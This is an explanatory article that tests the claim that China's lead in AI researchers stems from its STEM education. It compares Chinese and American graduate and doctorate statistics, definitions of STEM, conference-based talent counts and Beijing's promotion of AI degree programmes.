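# China's STEM education and its lead in AI researchers

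## The claim that STEM education gives China its lead in AI researchers

China trains more students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) than any other country, and it also has the most people publishing research on artificial intelligence. Journalists and academics often attribute this lead in researchers to STEM education. The link is plausible because AI research requires mathematics and programming, and most people learn both in a STEM degree. But most Chinese STEM graduates go into other work, and many of those who become leading AI researchers have done so in the United States.

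A prominent recent version of the claim appeared in The Economist on 25 March 2026. In *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*, The Economist reported that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, and expected the gap to widen. Alongside the headcount, it reported that roughly two-fifths of Chinese university students take STEM subjects, about double the American share.

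### Where the article's figures come from

The numbers in the article come from different sources. *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, the London newspaper City AM's retelling for British readers, keeps most of the attributions separate.

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined | Digital Science, a research-data company |
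| About half the researchers at a leading AI conference in 2025 started out in China, against 29 per cent in 2019 | The magazine's own study of the conference |
| Nine of the ten most common undergraduate universities at that conference are Chinese | The same study |
| Nearly 70 per cent of researchers with a Chinese first degree were in China in 2025, more than double the 2019 share | The same study, by all appearances |
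| Nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, against about 30 per cent in the West | No source named; probably Digital Science |
| About 40 per cent of Chinese students take STEM subjects, roughly double the Western proportion | No source named |

Digital Science runs Dimensions, a large database of publications, grants and patents. It counts people as active AI researchers if it can identify them from recent AI papers, so the total depends on how it identifies them. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), the company's own press release, gave China 30,000 active AI researchers in July 2025. By November 2026, the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) was citing the company for 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States, in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Growth alone is unlikely to explain a 70 per cent rise in sixteen months. A longer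 time window or a looser definition probably accounts for part of it.

City AM credits the headcount to Digital Science but gives no source for the 40 per cent STEM share, which makes the share the weaker part of the claim. The findings Ellis lists don't cover STEM enrolment either, so there is no good reason to treat the share as a Digital Science result. *The Global Distribution of STEM Graduates*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has the closest match. It reports that over 40 per cent of Chinese graduates had a STEM degree, against 20 per cent of American ones. There is no direct evidence that the figure came from there, but if it did, it describes people who graduated in 2020, not students enrolled in 2026.

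City AM compares China with "Western countries" in general, but the doubling holds for the comparison with the United States. Germany's share is above 30 per cent in CSET's data.

### Chinese higher education in outline

Almost every route into a Chinese university requires the gaokao, the national entrance examination, for which more than 13 million people registered in 2025. Everyone takes Chinese, mathematics and a foreign language. In most provinces, candidates also take either physics or history and two further subjects, and this choice, made at about sixteen, rules out many degree courses. Universities offer a fixed number of places per province and per subject. Each province ranks its own candidates, and a candidate's rank determines which of their listed choices they get. The education authorities approve the number of places, so the share of Chinese students who study STEM reflects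 officials' plans as well as students' preferences.

High scorers go to bachelor's universities, where most degrees take four years. Lower scorers go to vocational colleges, which mostly teach three-year courses below the bachelor's level, in fields such as nursing, machine tools and e-commerce. These colleges admit slightly more than half of each year's new students. Many of their courses count as STEM, though hardly any of their graduates are likely to go into AI research.

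The Chinese government gives extra money to the universities and disciplines on its Double First-Class list, hoping to make them world-class. The 2022 list includes 147 of China's roughly 3,000 institutions of higher education. The best known are Peking University and Tsinghua University, both in Beijing.

In 1999 the Chinese government began rapidly expanding higher education, and the yearly intake grew from about one million students in 1998 to about ten million in 2023. Brown (2025), in *Chinese education and the plan for technology dominance*, says China now has 3,000 universities and an enrolment rate of 60 per cent among young adults. (Brown's starting point, 122 universities in the 1990s, is much too low; official counts for the late 1990s are above a thousand.) *America's Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that the number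 of STEM doctorates also rose, from 7,520 in 2000 to more than 50,970 in 2022 in China, and from 17,830 to 33,820 in the United States.

The first students admitted under the expansion graduated around 2003 and are now in their mid-forties. Most Chinese AI researchers are younger, so they studied in the enlarged system.

### Why a conference stands in for the profession

No country keeps a register of AI researchers, so analysts use the public author lists of annual conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their best work and where it appears faster than in journals. They usually choose the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which had an acceptance rate of about 20 per cent in 2019, according to an earlier study from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. An analyst can look up the accepted authors' CVs and personal pages and record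 where each took a first degree, did graduate work and now works.

The Carnegie Endowment's China centre repeated the exercise on the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* defends the use of one conference mainly on the grounds that it allows like-for-like comparison over time and picks out the people most likely to push the technology forward. Both reasons are fair, but the second is weaker than it was because NeurIPS authors, though still a selected group, are a broader one than in 2019. The conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, about four times as many papers as in 2019. The method also misses anyone whose employer keeps research secret.

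Papers do not list researchers' nationalities, so these studies use the country of the first degree, which the Carnegie Endowment calls a rough proxy for origin. A student from Shanghai who took a bachelor's degree in Toronto counts as Canadian. That is a flaw when studying immigration, but the measure is close to the right one for studying what Chinese education produces.

### The chain from students to researchers

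The claim about STEM education compresses several steps, and writing them as a product makes it possible to test each one:

new top AI researchers working in China per year = G × s × a × t × h + F

- G is the number of people who graduate each year.
- s is the STEM share of those graduates.
- a is the fraction of STEM graduates who enter AI.
- t is the fraction of those who reach the top of the field, for instance by publishing at NeurIPS.
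- h is the fraction of those who work in China, including people who left and came back.
- F is the number of top researchers whom China recruits from abroad.

The product is a yearly flow, whereas the published headcounts include researchers from many graduating classes. Someone with a paper at NeurIPS in 2025 also probably chose a degree subject between five and twenty years earlier, so the share of students in STEM today is relevant to the number of researchers in the 2030s.

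An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. Suppose a country has a million graduates a year, 20 per cent of them in STEM. If 2 per cent of the STEM graduates enter AI, that is 4,000 people. If 5 per cent of them become top researchers, and 35 per cent of those 200 work in that country, it gains 70 top researchers a year. If the STEM share doubles to 40 per cent and nothing else changes, it gains 140.

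Other terms may change when the STEM share rises. The additional STEM students may be different from the ones already there. If they mostly study civil engineering or attend vocational colleges, a falls as s rises. If the country has supervisors and jobs for only 4,000 new people in AI each year, doubling the STEM share halves a, and the gain stays at 70. The terms can also reinforce each other. More applicants for the same number of good places should mean better students in them, which raises t. If the number of places can grow too, the gain is then more than 140. We can't tell from the multiplication alone which of these has happened in China.

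In the invented country, raising h from 35 to 70 per cent also gives 140 researchers, without any extra STEM students. Something similar seems to have happened in China, where the share of Chinese-educated researchers who stay more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, according to figures that City AM repeats.

F is small for China and large for the United States. Carnegie Endowment found that 57 per cent of its 2025 sample had a first degree from China and that 69 per cent of these worked in China, which is about 39 per cent of the sample. In total, 41 per cent of the sample worked in China, so people with first degrees from elsewhere add only about two points. For the United States, 13 per cent of the sample had a first degree from the country and 89 per cent of these stayed, which accounts for 12 of the 34 per cent who worked there. The other 22 points are people with first degrees from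 abroad. To attract more foreign researchers, the Chinese government has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants over the past two years, but *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times report republished in The Straits Times, describes limited results.

America's position therefore depends heavily on a factor unrelated to how many Americans study STEM. Comparing the two countries' STEM shares leaves this factor out, so the comparison would be misleading even if both shares were accurate.

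### Two readings of the lead

On one reading, China's lead in AI researchers depends on mass STEM education. Brown, who directs the Lau China Institute at King's College London, calls the five million STEM graduates that China produces each year the country's most important asset, and puts the number at ten times America's. Damien Ma of Carnegie China makes a similar argument with smaller numbers in a Washington Post article summarised by 凤凰网. He compares about 1.7 million STEM bachelor's degrees in China in 2020 with 500,000 in the United States, and argues that this advantage took decades to build and would be hard for others to copy. The two figures for China differ largely because they count different qualifications and subjects. Both arguments are about volume, since with so many people starting, even a tiny fraction reaching the top makes a large group.

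The other reading gives more weight to later factors: a few strong universities, an industry that hires, and graduates who stay. The think tank MacroPolo ran the NeurIPS studies before the Carnegie Endowment took them over. Its report *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* leaned this way, explaining the growth of China's talent pool by the needs of its own AI industry. Ruihan Huang, one of the lead authors, told MIT Technology Review (2024) that Chinese universities had expanded to some 2,000 AI majors because the country was also building an industry to employ the graduates. Carnegie offers two likely causes for the recent rise in retention, more AI jobs at home and tighter American visa rules, neither of which concerns STEM enrolment.

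Some evidence counts against the simplest form of the first reading. According to ITIF, China awarded 2.1 times as many first degrees in science and engineering as the United States in 2011 and about 2.2 times as many in 2020. The ratio barely changed during the years when many of today's young researchers were graduating, yet the share of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China rose from 29 to 51 per cent between 2019 and 2025. The number of degrees may help explain why China has a lead, but it explains much less about why the lead grew so fast.

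India also fits the claim poorly. CSET found that more than 30 per cent of Indian graduates have STEM degrees, well above the American share, and India has a very large population. But the Carnegie Endowment found that India's share of top AI talent was falling, and its list of leading institutions included none from India in either 2022 or 2025.

China's AI researchers come from more than a handful of famous universities, though they may still come from a small part of a system of 3,000 institutions. 凤凰网 reports that Tsinghua, the most common undergraduate university in The Economist's study, supplied only 4 per cent of the 2025 authors, so the top nine Chinese universities could have supplied at most 36 per cent. Chinese universities as a whole supplied 51 per cent. At least 15 percentage points therefore came from outside the top nine, which is more than all US universities combined contributed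 in Carnegie's sample.

The two accounts lead to different advice. If the number of STEM graduates matters most, a government that moves students out of law and into engineering should see more AI researchers in ten or fifteen years. If good doctoral places, jobs and graduates' willingness to stay limit the number of AI researchers, the same policy would mostly produce more engineers.

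## Counting STEM students in China and the United States

The comparison of 40 per cent with 20 per cent is accurate only for one definition of STEM and one range of qualifications. With other defensible definitions and ranges, the American share can be as low as 18 per cent or as high as 50 per cent.

### The CSET count

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted people who graduated in 2020. Its totals were 3.57 million STEM graduates in China and 820,000 in the United States. (Fortune (2025) prints the same two numbers but credits them to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, probably by mistake.)

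CSET took its subject categories from UNESCO and the OECD. Its definition of STEM covers natural sciences, mathematics and statistics; information and communication technology; and engineering, manufacturing and construction. It excludes health, agriculture, psychology and the social sciences. CSET counted every level of higher education, from two-year American associate's degrees and three-year diplomas from Chinese vocational colleges up to doctorates.

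Newer data support the American figure. The supplementary tables of *STEM Talent* (2026), a National Science Board report to Congress, list the degrees that American institutions awarded in 2023 by level and field. With CSET's exclusions applied, STEM accounts for about 754,000 of the 3.94 million degrees, or 19 per cent. That count omits "technology and technical fields", which the Board lists separately but UNESCO would probably class mostly as engineering. Including them raises the total to 808,000, or 20.5 per cent, very close to CSET's result for 2020.

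### Which subjects count

The National Science Board uses a wider category, "science and engineering" (S&E), which includes agriculture, psychology and social sciences. It also has an "S&E-related" category, mostly health degrees such as nursing. The American share depends heavily on which fields are counted, as these percentages from the board's 2023 degree counts show.

| Subjects included | Share of bachelor's degrees | Share of degrees at all levels |
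|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 6% | 5% |
| Engineering and computing | 12% | 11% |
| Engineering, computing, mathematics and natural sciences | 23% | 19% |
| All S&E, including agriculture, psychology and social sciences | 40% | 32% |
| S&E and S&E-related, including health | 56% | 50% |

The S&E share also varies by level of study. It is 15 per cent for associate's degrees and 29 per cent for master's degrees, both below the bachelor's share, but 79 per cent for doctorates.

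On the S&E definition, the United States has about the same share as China. ASME, the American society of mechanical engineers, reports in *By the Numbers* that science and engineering account for around 40 per cent of first degrees in most major countries, including the United States, but that the mix of subjects differs. American students take far more psychology and social science, which together make up 39 per cent of the S&E bachelor's degrees in the Board's 2023 data.

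The narrower definition is better for a question about AI researchers. Some psychologists and economists move into AI, but their degrees usually contain much less mathematics and programming than a degree in computing or physics. Even the narrower definition is loose, since it counts a graduate in civil engineering or marine biology the same as one in computer science.

Chinese officials use their own broad category, which groups science and engineering with agriculture and medicine. In a China Daily report, an education ministry official described efforts to train more STEM talent and then said that 60 per cent of new master's students in 2023 were in those four fields. That figure is not directly comparable with CSET's 20 per cent for the United States, which excludes medicine and covers graduates at every level.

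NCSES's *International Comparisons of S&E Higher Education* has the most useful breakdown of Chinese bachelor's degrees. NCSES is the US government's statistical agency for science, and its Chinese figures come largely from China's Ministry of Education. In 2020, engineering (including computing) accounted for 32.8 per cent of Chinese bachelor's degrees and the natural sciences and mathematics for 6.5 per cent, a total of 39.3 per cent.

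More recent ministry figures cover engineering but not science. HolonIQ's *China’s 2021 Bachelor’s Graduates by Field of Study (Thousands of Students)* (2022) shows that engineering still accounted for one in three bachelor's graduates at public universities in 2021. Xinhua's *China has world's largest engineering education system* (2023) reports that in November 2023 Wu Yan, a deputy education minister, put the number of engineering undergraduates at more than 6.7 million. That was again about a third of China's roughly 20 million bachelor's students. It was only 14 per cent of China's total enrolment of 47.63 million, which also includes vocational and postgraduate students.

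### Which students count

Including vocational colleges raises the number of Chinese STEM graduates much more than it raises STEM's share of all graduates. The NCSES percentages imply about 1.66 million bachelor's graduates in STEM in 2020, fewer than half of CSET's 3.57 million. The other 1.9 million had vocational diplomas or postgraduate degrees. Chinese universities awarded only about 700,000 postgraduate degrees that year in all subjects, so vocational colleges must have supplied well over a million of CSET's STEM graduates. STEM's share was 41 per cent across all levels and 39 per cent for bachelor's degrees.

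In the United States, including associate's degrees lowers the STEM share from 23 or 24 per cent to around 20, because only about one in ten of them is in a STEM subject. The claim that China's STEM share is double America's therefore depends partly on counting two-year and three-year courses, which produce hardly any AI researchers. Among bachelor's graduates in 2020, the Chinese share was about 1.7 times the American one.

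The STEM share of students, which The Economist gives, can differ from the STEM share of graduates, which CSET gives, because students drop out and change subject. The National Science Board reports on a survey that followed Americans who were in ninth grade, aged about 14, in 2009. Of those who went on to further study, 38 per cent started in a STEM subject, but of those who had finished a qualification by 2021, 47 per cent had one in STEM. More people switched into STEM than out of it, and those who started in other subjects were more likely to leave without a qualification. The survey counts health and psychology as STEM, so neither percentage is comparable with CSET's, but the nine-point difference between them is large enough to matter. The difference is probably smaller in China, where students apply for a particular course and most complete it.

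About 147,000 of the 808,000 American STEM degrees in the 2023 recount went to people on temporary visas. Among American citizens and residents, 18 per cent of degrees were in STEM. If visa holders' share of STEM degrees was similar in 2020, excluding them would raise CSET's ratio of 4.35 to one to about 5.3 to one. Most of the visa holders earned master's degrees. They took 60 per cent of computing master's degrees in 2023, compared with 9 per cent of computing bachelor's degrees.

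A measure of what American schools and colleges do for American children should probably exclude foreign students, but a measure of where AI researchers train should include them, because American universities taught them. Including them counts some people in both countries, since a student with a bachelor's degree from Wuhan and a master's from Boston is a STEM graduate of China in one year and of the United States in another.

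### How much of the gap comes from the STEM share

China can have more STEM graduates than the United States because a larger percentage of its graduates study STEM or because it has more graduates of every kind. The two effects multiply:

ratio of STEM graduates = ratio of STEM shares × ratio of all graduates

By CSET's totals, China had 3.57 million STEM graduates and the United States had 0.82 million, a ratio of 4.35. CSET gives the STEM share of China's graduates only as "over 40 percent". Assuming it was 41 percent, compared with 20 percent in the United States, the ratio of shares is 2.05. The totals and shares together imply about 8.7 million graduates in all fields in China and 4.1 million in the United States, a ratio of 2.12. Multiplying 2.05 by 2.12 gives the STEM graduate ratio of 4.35.

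The STEM share accounts for about half of the gap. Two equal factors would each be 2.09, the square root of 4.35, and both actual factors are close to that. More precisely, the logarithm of 2.05 is 49 per cent of the logarithm of 4.35. Putting the Chinese share at 40 or 42 per cent changes this result by only one or two percentage points.

Even if only 20 per cent of Chinese graduates had taken STEM subjects, China would have had 1.74 million STEM graduates in 2020, more than twice as many as the United States. This calculation doesn't establish a cause, because the Chinese government expanded higher education and approved the number of places in each subject at the same time. A smaller engineering sector might have meant a smaller higher education system overall.

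The NCSES data allow the same calculation for bachelor's degrees, which are more relevant to AI research. They imply that China awarded about 4.21 million bachelor's degrees in 2020 and the United States about 2.04 million. China therefore had 2.07 times as many bachelor's graduates across all fields, a ratio that doesn't depend on how STEM is defined.

| Graduates in 2020 | China | United States | Ratio | Ratio of shares | Ratio of all graduates | Part of the gap due to the share |
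|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels, CSET's STEM subjects | 3.57m | 0.82m | 4.35 | 2.05 | 2.12 | 49% |
| Bachelor's, all S&E | 1.98m | 0.90m | 2.20 | 1.06 | 2.07 | 8% |
| Bachelor's, without agriculture, psychology and social sciences | 1.66m | 0.48m | 3.44 | 1.67 | 2.07 | 41% |
| Bachelor's, engineering and computing | 1.38m | 0.27m | 5.21 | 2.52 | 2.07 | 56% |

Depending on how STEM is defined, the STEM share explains between almost none and slightly more than half of the gap. The 2.2 to one ratio that ITIF uses covers all science and engineering degrees, and 44 per cent of the American ones are in social and behavioural sciences, so the ratio understates China's lead in technical subjects.

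China's advantage is also confined to engineering and computing. The natural sciences and mathematics account for 10.6 per cent of bachelor's degrees in the United States and 6.5 per cent in China. China still awards more of these degrees, about 270,000 against 220,000, because it has twice as many graduates overall. Many of the American degrees are in biology. The NCSES data don't separate mathematics from the other sciences, or computing from engineering in China, so they don't show how many Chinese graduates took the two subjects closest to AI.

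The number of graduates depends on the size of the population and the chance of getting a degree. China had about 4.5 times as many people aged 20 to 34 as the United States in 2020, but a young person in China was less than half as likely to earn a bachelor's degree in a given year. NCSES reports 1,317 S&E first degrees per 100,000 people of that age in the United States and 650 in China. Without agriculture, psychology and social sciences, the rates are about 705 in the United States and 545 in China. The Chinese rate is higher only for engineering and computing, at about 455 compared with 390. The American rates include foreign students, but few of them study at bachelor's level.

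In 2020, young Americans were more likely than young Chinese people to earn a STEM bachelor's degree, although Chinese graduates were much more likely to have studied STEM. China still produced more STEM graduates, and the largest single reason was its larger population.

### Why other published totals disagree

Most conflicting STEM totals differ because they cover different levels of study, subjects or years. One check is to divide a STEM total by the number of all graduates in the same year. If the result for China is far from 40 per cent, the total probably covers something else.

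Claims that China produces five million STEM graduates a year pass this check, at least for recent years. The figure appears in Chinese official and state-linked outlets, including IPRCC's *China's demographic dividend is turning into talent dividend* and Huanqiu's *中国每年超500万STEM毕业生,全球领先!*, neither of which defines it clearly. China had 12.22 million graduates at all levels in 2025, and 41 per cent of that is about five million. The education ministry expects 12.7 million graduates in 2026 (Zou, 2025, *China to have 12.7 million new college graduates next year*). The five million figure and CSET's 3.57 million could therefore use the same definition for different years, although the higher figure might also include some medicine or agriculture graduates.

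If the definition is the same, the gap with the United States has grown to about six to one, since the American total was still around 0.8 million in 2023. Nearly all of that growth would come from a rise in the total number of Chinese graduates, because the calculation uses the same STEM share as in 2020. The growth would also include more people from vocational colleges, so it is weak evidence about the supply of future AI researchers.

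Brown's ratio of ten to one is harder to defend. If China's number is five million, the ratio implies an American number of 500,000, which is roughly the count of STEM bachelor's degrees alone. The Chinese number almost certainly includes vocational diplomas and postgraduate degrees, so leaving out American associate's and master's degrees inflates the ratio. Damien Ma compares only bachelor's degrees, 1.7 million in China and 500,000 in the United States, and the NCSES data give almost the same result.

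Semafor's *Chinese universities rise in global rankings* (2026) gives another popular ratio, "more than eight to one", without a source. It may come from the World Economic Forum's figures for 2016, which IndustryWeek's *The Countries With The Most STEM Graduates* reports as 4.7 million STEM graduates in China and 568,000 in the United States, a ratio of 8.3 to one.

The figure of 4.7 million STEM graduates for China looks too high. IndustryWeek also gives China's STEM share as 40 per cent in 2013, and at that rate 4.7 million STEM graduates would require nearly 12 million graduates in total. China's ordinary universities and colleges did not reach that level until the mid-2020s. The World Economic Forum may have included adult and online courses, which the usual totals leave out. The figure cannot be checked against UNESCO data because UNESCO published none for China, as the Forum acknowledged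 (World Economic Forum, 2023).

Taken together, the Forum's and CSET's figures would mean that between 2016 and 2020 the Chinese total fell by 24 per cent and the American total rose by 44 per cent. According to NCSES, S&E bachelor's degrees rose over the same four years by 11 per cent in China and 17 per cent in the United States. Real changes in education can't explain the fall in the China-to-US ratio from 8.3 to 4.35, so the two counts must use different definitions. A ratio of eight to one quoted for 2026 is probably a ten-year-old figure.

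Writers sometimes illustrate the scale of China's STEM talent with a total that covers every subject. The Washington think tank Brookings uses the 12.22 million people due to graduate in 2025, and calls this the pipeline "at the undergraduate level". That total includes graduates in law and literature, and postgraduates as well.

In 2020, engineering and computing together made up 33 per cent of bachelor's degrees in China and 13 per cent in the United States. The Chinese share was about two and a half times the American one, a larger gap than for STEM as a whole. Writers often compare a Chinese engineering share of about a third with an American share of about 5 per cent, which suggests that Chinese students are more than six times as likely to choose engineering. The 5 per cent is correct for American degrees at all levels, but the Chinese figure covers only bachelor's degrees and includes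 computing, which American statistics list separately.

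## From STEM degrees to AI degrees and doctorates

Most of China's STEM graduates never work on AI. If STEM's share of graduates stayed near 41 per cent, Chinese universities and colleges have produced roughly 40 million of them in the past ten years. Digital Science's highest count is 51,000 active AI researchers in the country. Even if all of them graduated in those ten years, only about one STEM graduate in 800 went into AI research.

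Counting graduates by level and subject gives a closer estimate of how many might become AI researchers. The education ministry's statistical bulletin for 2025, *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026), lists graduates by level but not by subject, so the subject estimates below use older shares. STEM subjects made up 39 per cent of bachelor's degrees in 2020, according to the NCSES data, and engineering made up 37 per cent of doctorates in 2022, according to the National Science Board.

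| Graduates in China, 2025 | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All levels and subjects | 12.22m | Ministry count |
| Bachelor's, all subjects | 5.32m | Ministry count |
| Bachelor's, STEM | about 2.1m | Estimate from the 2020 share |
| Master's, all subjects | 1.05m | Ministry count |
| Doctorates, all subjects | 112,900 | Ministry count |
| Doctorates, engineering and computing | about 42,000 | Estimate from the 2022 share |

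China's published doctoral statistics include computing under engineering, so they do not show how many of those 42,000 people studied anything close to AI.

### How Beijing steers students towards AI

Chinese universities can't freely create degrees. The education ministry keeps a catalogue of undergraduate majors, each with a code. The AI major's code is 080717T, in which 08 stands for engineering, 0807 for the electronics and information group, 17 for the major's place in that group, and T for a specially established major.

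Each year universities tell the Ministry of Education which majors they want to open. If a major is new to the catalogue, or on a controlled list that includes law and clinical medicine, the ministry has to approve it. Otherwise, the university usually only has to register it. The hundreds of universities that follow the first ones into a new subject therefore face much less review than the first ones did.

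AI followed this route. Dahlia Peterson, then an analyst at CSET, described the early years in her 2023 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. In 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan that called for an AI major. A 2018 ministry plan set targets for 2020 of 50 AI institutes or research centres and 100 majors combining AI with another subject. The ministry approved the first 35 AI programmes in 2019. Another 310 universities added the major over the next two years and 95 more in 2022, bringing the total to 440. By 2025 more than 600 offered it, nearly half of China's 1,278 ordinary bachelor's universities.

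Enrolment figures for the AI major are rarely public, so the number of students is hard to estimate from the number of universities offering it. If each of 600 programmes admitted 100 students a year, the major would take 60,000, or about 1.2 per cent of the 5.04 million people who started an ordinary bachelor's degree in 2025. The intake of 100 is a guess, but it would have to be several times larger for the major to have much effect on China's overall STEM share.

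The later programmes are also probably weaker. All nine members of the C9 League, China's rough equivalent of the Ivy League, had the major by 2022. Peterson found that the universities that added it that year were mostly lower-tier, with a few exceptions such as Peking University, and included several vocational colleges in rural areas. She warned that a centralised push could spread AI courses faster than good curricula and teachers.

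Some counts of AI programmes are much higher, but the 2,000 or so AI majors that Ruihan Huang mentioned to MIT Technology Review must include related subjects. Peterson found 34 other majors, created between 2016 and 2021, with "intelligent" in their names, in fields from medicine to agriculture. Many of their graduates will apply AI in other industries rather than do AI research.

Since 2023 the government has been changing the whole range of degrees as well as adding AI. That year the ministry and four other departments told universities to adjust about 20 per cent of their programmes by 2025, counting each major at each university as one programme. Openings and closures both count towards the target, so it measures turnover. A university that replaces an old engineering degree with a new one contributes to it without training more engineers.

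In 2025 the ministry also created a fast track for majors it considers strategically urgent. An early example was a degree in low-altitude technology, which covers drones and flying taxis. The ministry continued to add and close programmes in 2026, and gave leading universities extra undergraduate places.

Those extra places may matter more for AI research than the number of new programmes. Early in 2025, for example, Jin Li, the president of Fudan, a leading university in Shanghai, said that it would cut the liberal arts from between 30 and 40 per cent of undergraduate places to about 20 per cent and expand engineering and other technical subjects. Fudan admits roughly 4,000 undergraduates a year, so between 400 and 800 places would move out of the liberal arts.

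A change of that size raises the national STEM share by about a hundredth of a percentage point. But Fudan's students scored near the top of the gaokao, and a few hundred of them could easily produce more AI researchers than tens of thousands of extra places at weak colleges. The real gain may be smaller than the number of new places, because a strong candidate who wanted to study philosophy may go to another university instead of switching to engineering. Fudan would then fill its new places with people who would have studied engineering elsewhere.

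It is hard to say how much of the growth in AI degrees the government caused. Peterson ranks government policy first among the causes, ahead of universities' access to expertise and student demand, partly because few universities had AI programmes before the national plans. But AI has also been among the most popular majors with students since 2020. Without the plans, universities would probably have opened many of the same programmes, but later and less uniformly.

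### Counting degrees relevant to AI

Counting only degrees with "artificial intelligence" in the title would miss most of the people who can do AI research. American universities awarded 205 doctorates in "artificial intelligence" and 1,484 in "computer science" in 2022, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, which the White House published in January 2025. Thousands more people earned doctorates in mathematics and related fields.

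The council, which advises the US president, went through the 2,320 fields in American degree statistics and judged 154 of them relevant to AI. It sorted these by software or hardware and by direct or indirect relevance. Engineering accounted for 42 per cent of the AI-relevant degrees in 2022, computing for 37 per cent and mathematics for 14 per cent. About 55 per cent of these degrees were relevant to software.

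The list is broad enough to count welding engineering technology and occupational safety as indirectly relevant to hardware. That may suit a study of who can build chips and data centres, but only the software half of the list comes close to describing the training of AI researchers.

By this measure, the number of American bachelor's degrees relevant to AI more than doubled between 2010 and 2022. Master's degrees rose by 71 per cent and doctorates by 48 per cent.

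The council could not apply the same list to China, because the Chinese government publishes degree counts only for broad categories such as "science" and "engineering". It compared those two categories instead, leaving out medicine and agriculture. On that basis, Chinese universities awarded almost six bachelor's degrees for every American one in 2022, and 99 per cent more doctorates. The doctoral lead had been 65 per cent in 2018. (India also awarded more of the bachelor's degrees than the United States, but not more of the doctorates.)

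These ratios probably overstate China's lead. To match the Chinese categories, the Council of Economic Advisers chose six groups of American fields, but its notes indicate that it left out biology, which China's "science" category includes. The National Science Board ranks biology as the second-largest field for American research doctorates, so omitting it from only the American count makes a real difference. The council puts the doctoral ratio between 1.5 and two, depending on which American data it uses.

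The comparison also includes degrees unrelated to AI. About a third of the American graduates in the two broad categories had studied subjects such as meteorology or highway engineering, which have no connection to AI. There is no equivalent figure for China. If civil and mining engineering make up a larger share of engineering degrees in China than in the United States, China's lead in AI-relevant degrees is smaller than its lead in science and engineering as a whole.

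Newer data suggest that the gap has grown. China awarded about 82,000 doctorates in all subjects in 2022, 97,200 in 2024, according to the ministry's bulletin *2024 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2025), and 112,900 in 2025, a rise of 37 per cent in three years. If the mix of subjects stayed the same and American numbers stayed flat, as they roughly did from 2018 to 2022, the council's ratio of two to one would now be about 2.7 to one.

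The council also reported that the United States produced 90 per cent more top AI researchers with doctorates than China, despite awarding about half as many doctorates in science and engineering. By these figures, someone with an American doctorate was nearly four times as likely as someone with a Chinese one to become a top AI researcher. The figures describe the position before 2025, and China has gained ground since. Many of the people with American doctorates took their first degrees in China.

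### Doctorates in China and the United States

Doctorates are a better guide to the supply of researchers than bachelor's degrees, because doctoral students spend several years doing supervised research. They are still an imperfect measure, because some people do AI research without a doctorate. The council mentions that OpenAI has hired researchers just out of high school.

The National Science Board counted 53,400 science and engineering doctorates in China in 2022 and 44,700 in the United States, a ratio of 1.2 to one. The council's ratio for the same year was two to one. Most of the difference comes from which doctorates each source includes. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*, a CSET study by Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues (2021), shows how much this matters by counting doctorates under three definitions and projecting each count to 2025.

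| Subjects included | China, 2019 | US, 2019 | China, 2025 forecast | US, 2025 forecast | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM with health | 49,498 | 33,759 | 77,179 | 39,959 | 1.9 |
| STEM without health | 39,830 | 30,609 | 59,053 | 35,622 | 1.7 |
| Science and engineering, with social sciences | 41,890 | 43,398 | 61,326 | 49,538 | 1.2 |

Including the social sciences in the 2019 figures adds almost 13,000 American doctorates but only about 2,000 Chinese ones. Including health adds nearly 10,000 in China and about 3,000 in the United States. The widely quoted forecast of 77,000 Chinese doctorates against 40,000 American ones uses the definition of STEM most favourable to China, while the National Science Board's figures use the one most favourable to the United States.

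The choice of definition also changes when China took the lead. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that China passed the United States in STEM doctorates by 2007. When social sciences are included, their figures show the United States still slightly ahead in 2019, while the Board's figures show China overtaking it that year. This small disagreement is probably because the Board takes its American figures for this comparison from the OECD.

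None of the three definitions is ideal for AI. The middle row is the most useful, because a doctorate in dentistry is no more relevant to AI than one in sociology, but that row still covers far more than computing and mathematics.

### Checking the forecast for 2025

The Chinese half of the forecast is based on the finding that for every 100 students who started a STEM doctorate in China, about 93 received one six years later. In 2019, 83,134 people started, which gives a forecast of about 77,000 graduates in 2025.

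The ministry's total of 112,900 doctorates for 2025 covers every subject, so checking the forecast against it requires an estimate of the STEM share. In 2019 the share was 79 per cent, including health. If it has not changed, China awarded about 89,000 STEM doctorates in 2025, some 16 per cent more than forecast. The forecast would be right only if the share had fallen to 68 per cent, which is unlikely given how hard the government has pushed these subjects.

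A second check does not depend on that assumption. With social sciences included, growth at the forecast rate would have given China about 47,000 doctorates in 2022. The Board counted 53,400, so China was already well ahead of the forecast. Later years can't be compared directly yet because NCSES's *S&E doctoral degrees awarded, by selected country* (2026) has no Chinese figure after 2022.

The six-year delay seems to be the main error. If 83,134 people started STEM doctorates in 2019, about 105,000 started doctorates in all subjects, which is fewer than the 112,900 who graduated in 2025. Many of the 2025 graduates must therefore have started later, in larger classes. Zwetsloot and colleagues noted that their estimates might be conservative because most Chinese doctoral students finish in three to five years.

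CSET's forecast for the United States was probably a little high. CSET assumed growth of 2.85 per cent a year, but the National Science Board reports that science and engineering doctorates grew by 17 per cent over the decade to 2023, or about 1.6 per cent a year. At that rate the United States would have awarded about 37,000 STEM doctorates in 2025, and the ratio of Chinese to American doctorates would be around 2.4 to one instead of the 1.9 that CSET expected.

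China's lead will almost certainly grow. The number of people starting doctorates there rose 18 per cent, from 171,100 in 2024 to 201,600 in 2025. If 93 per cent of them finish, China will award about 187,000 doctorates a year in all subjects by around 2030.

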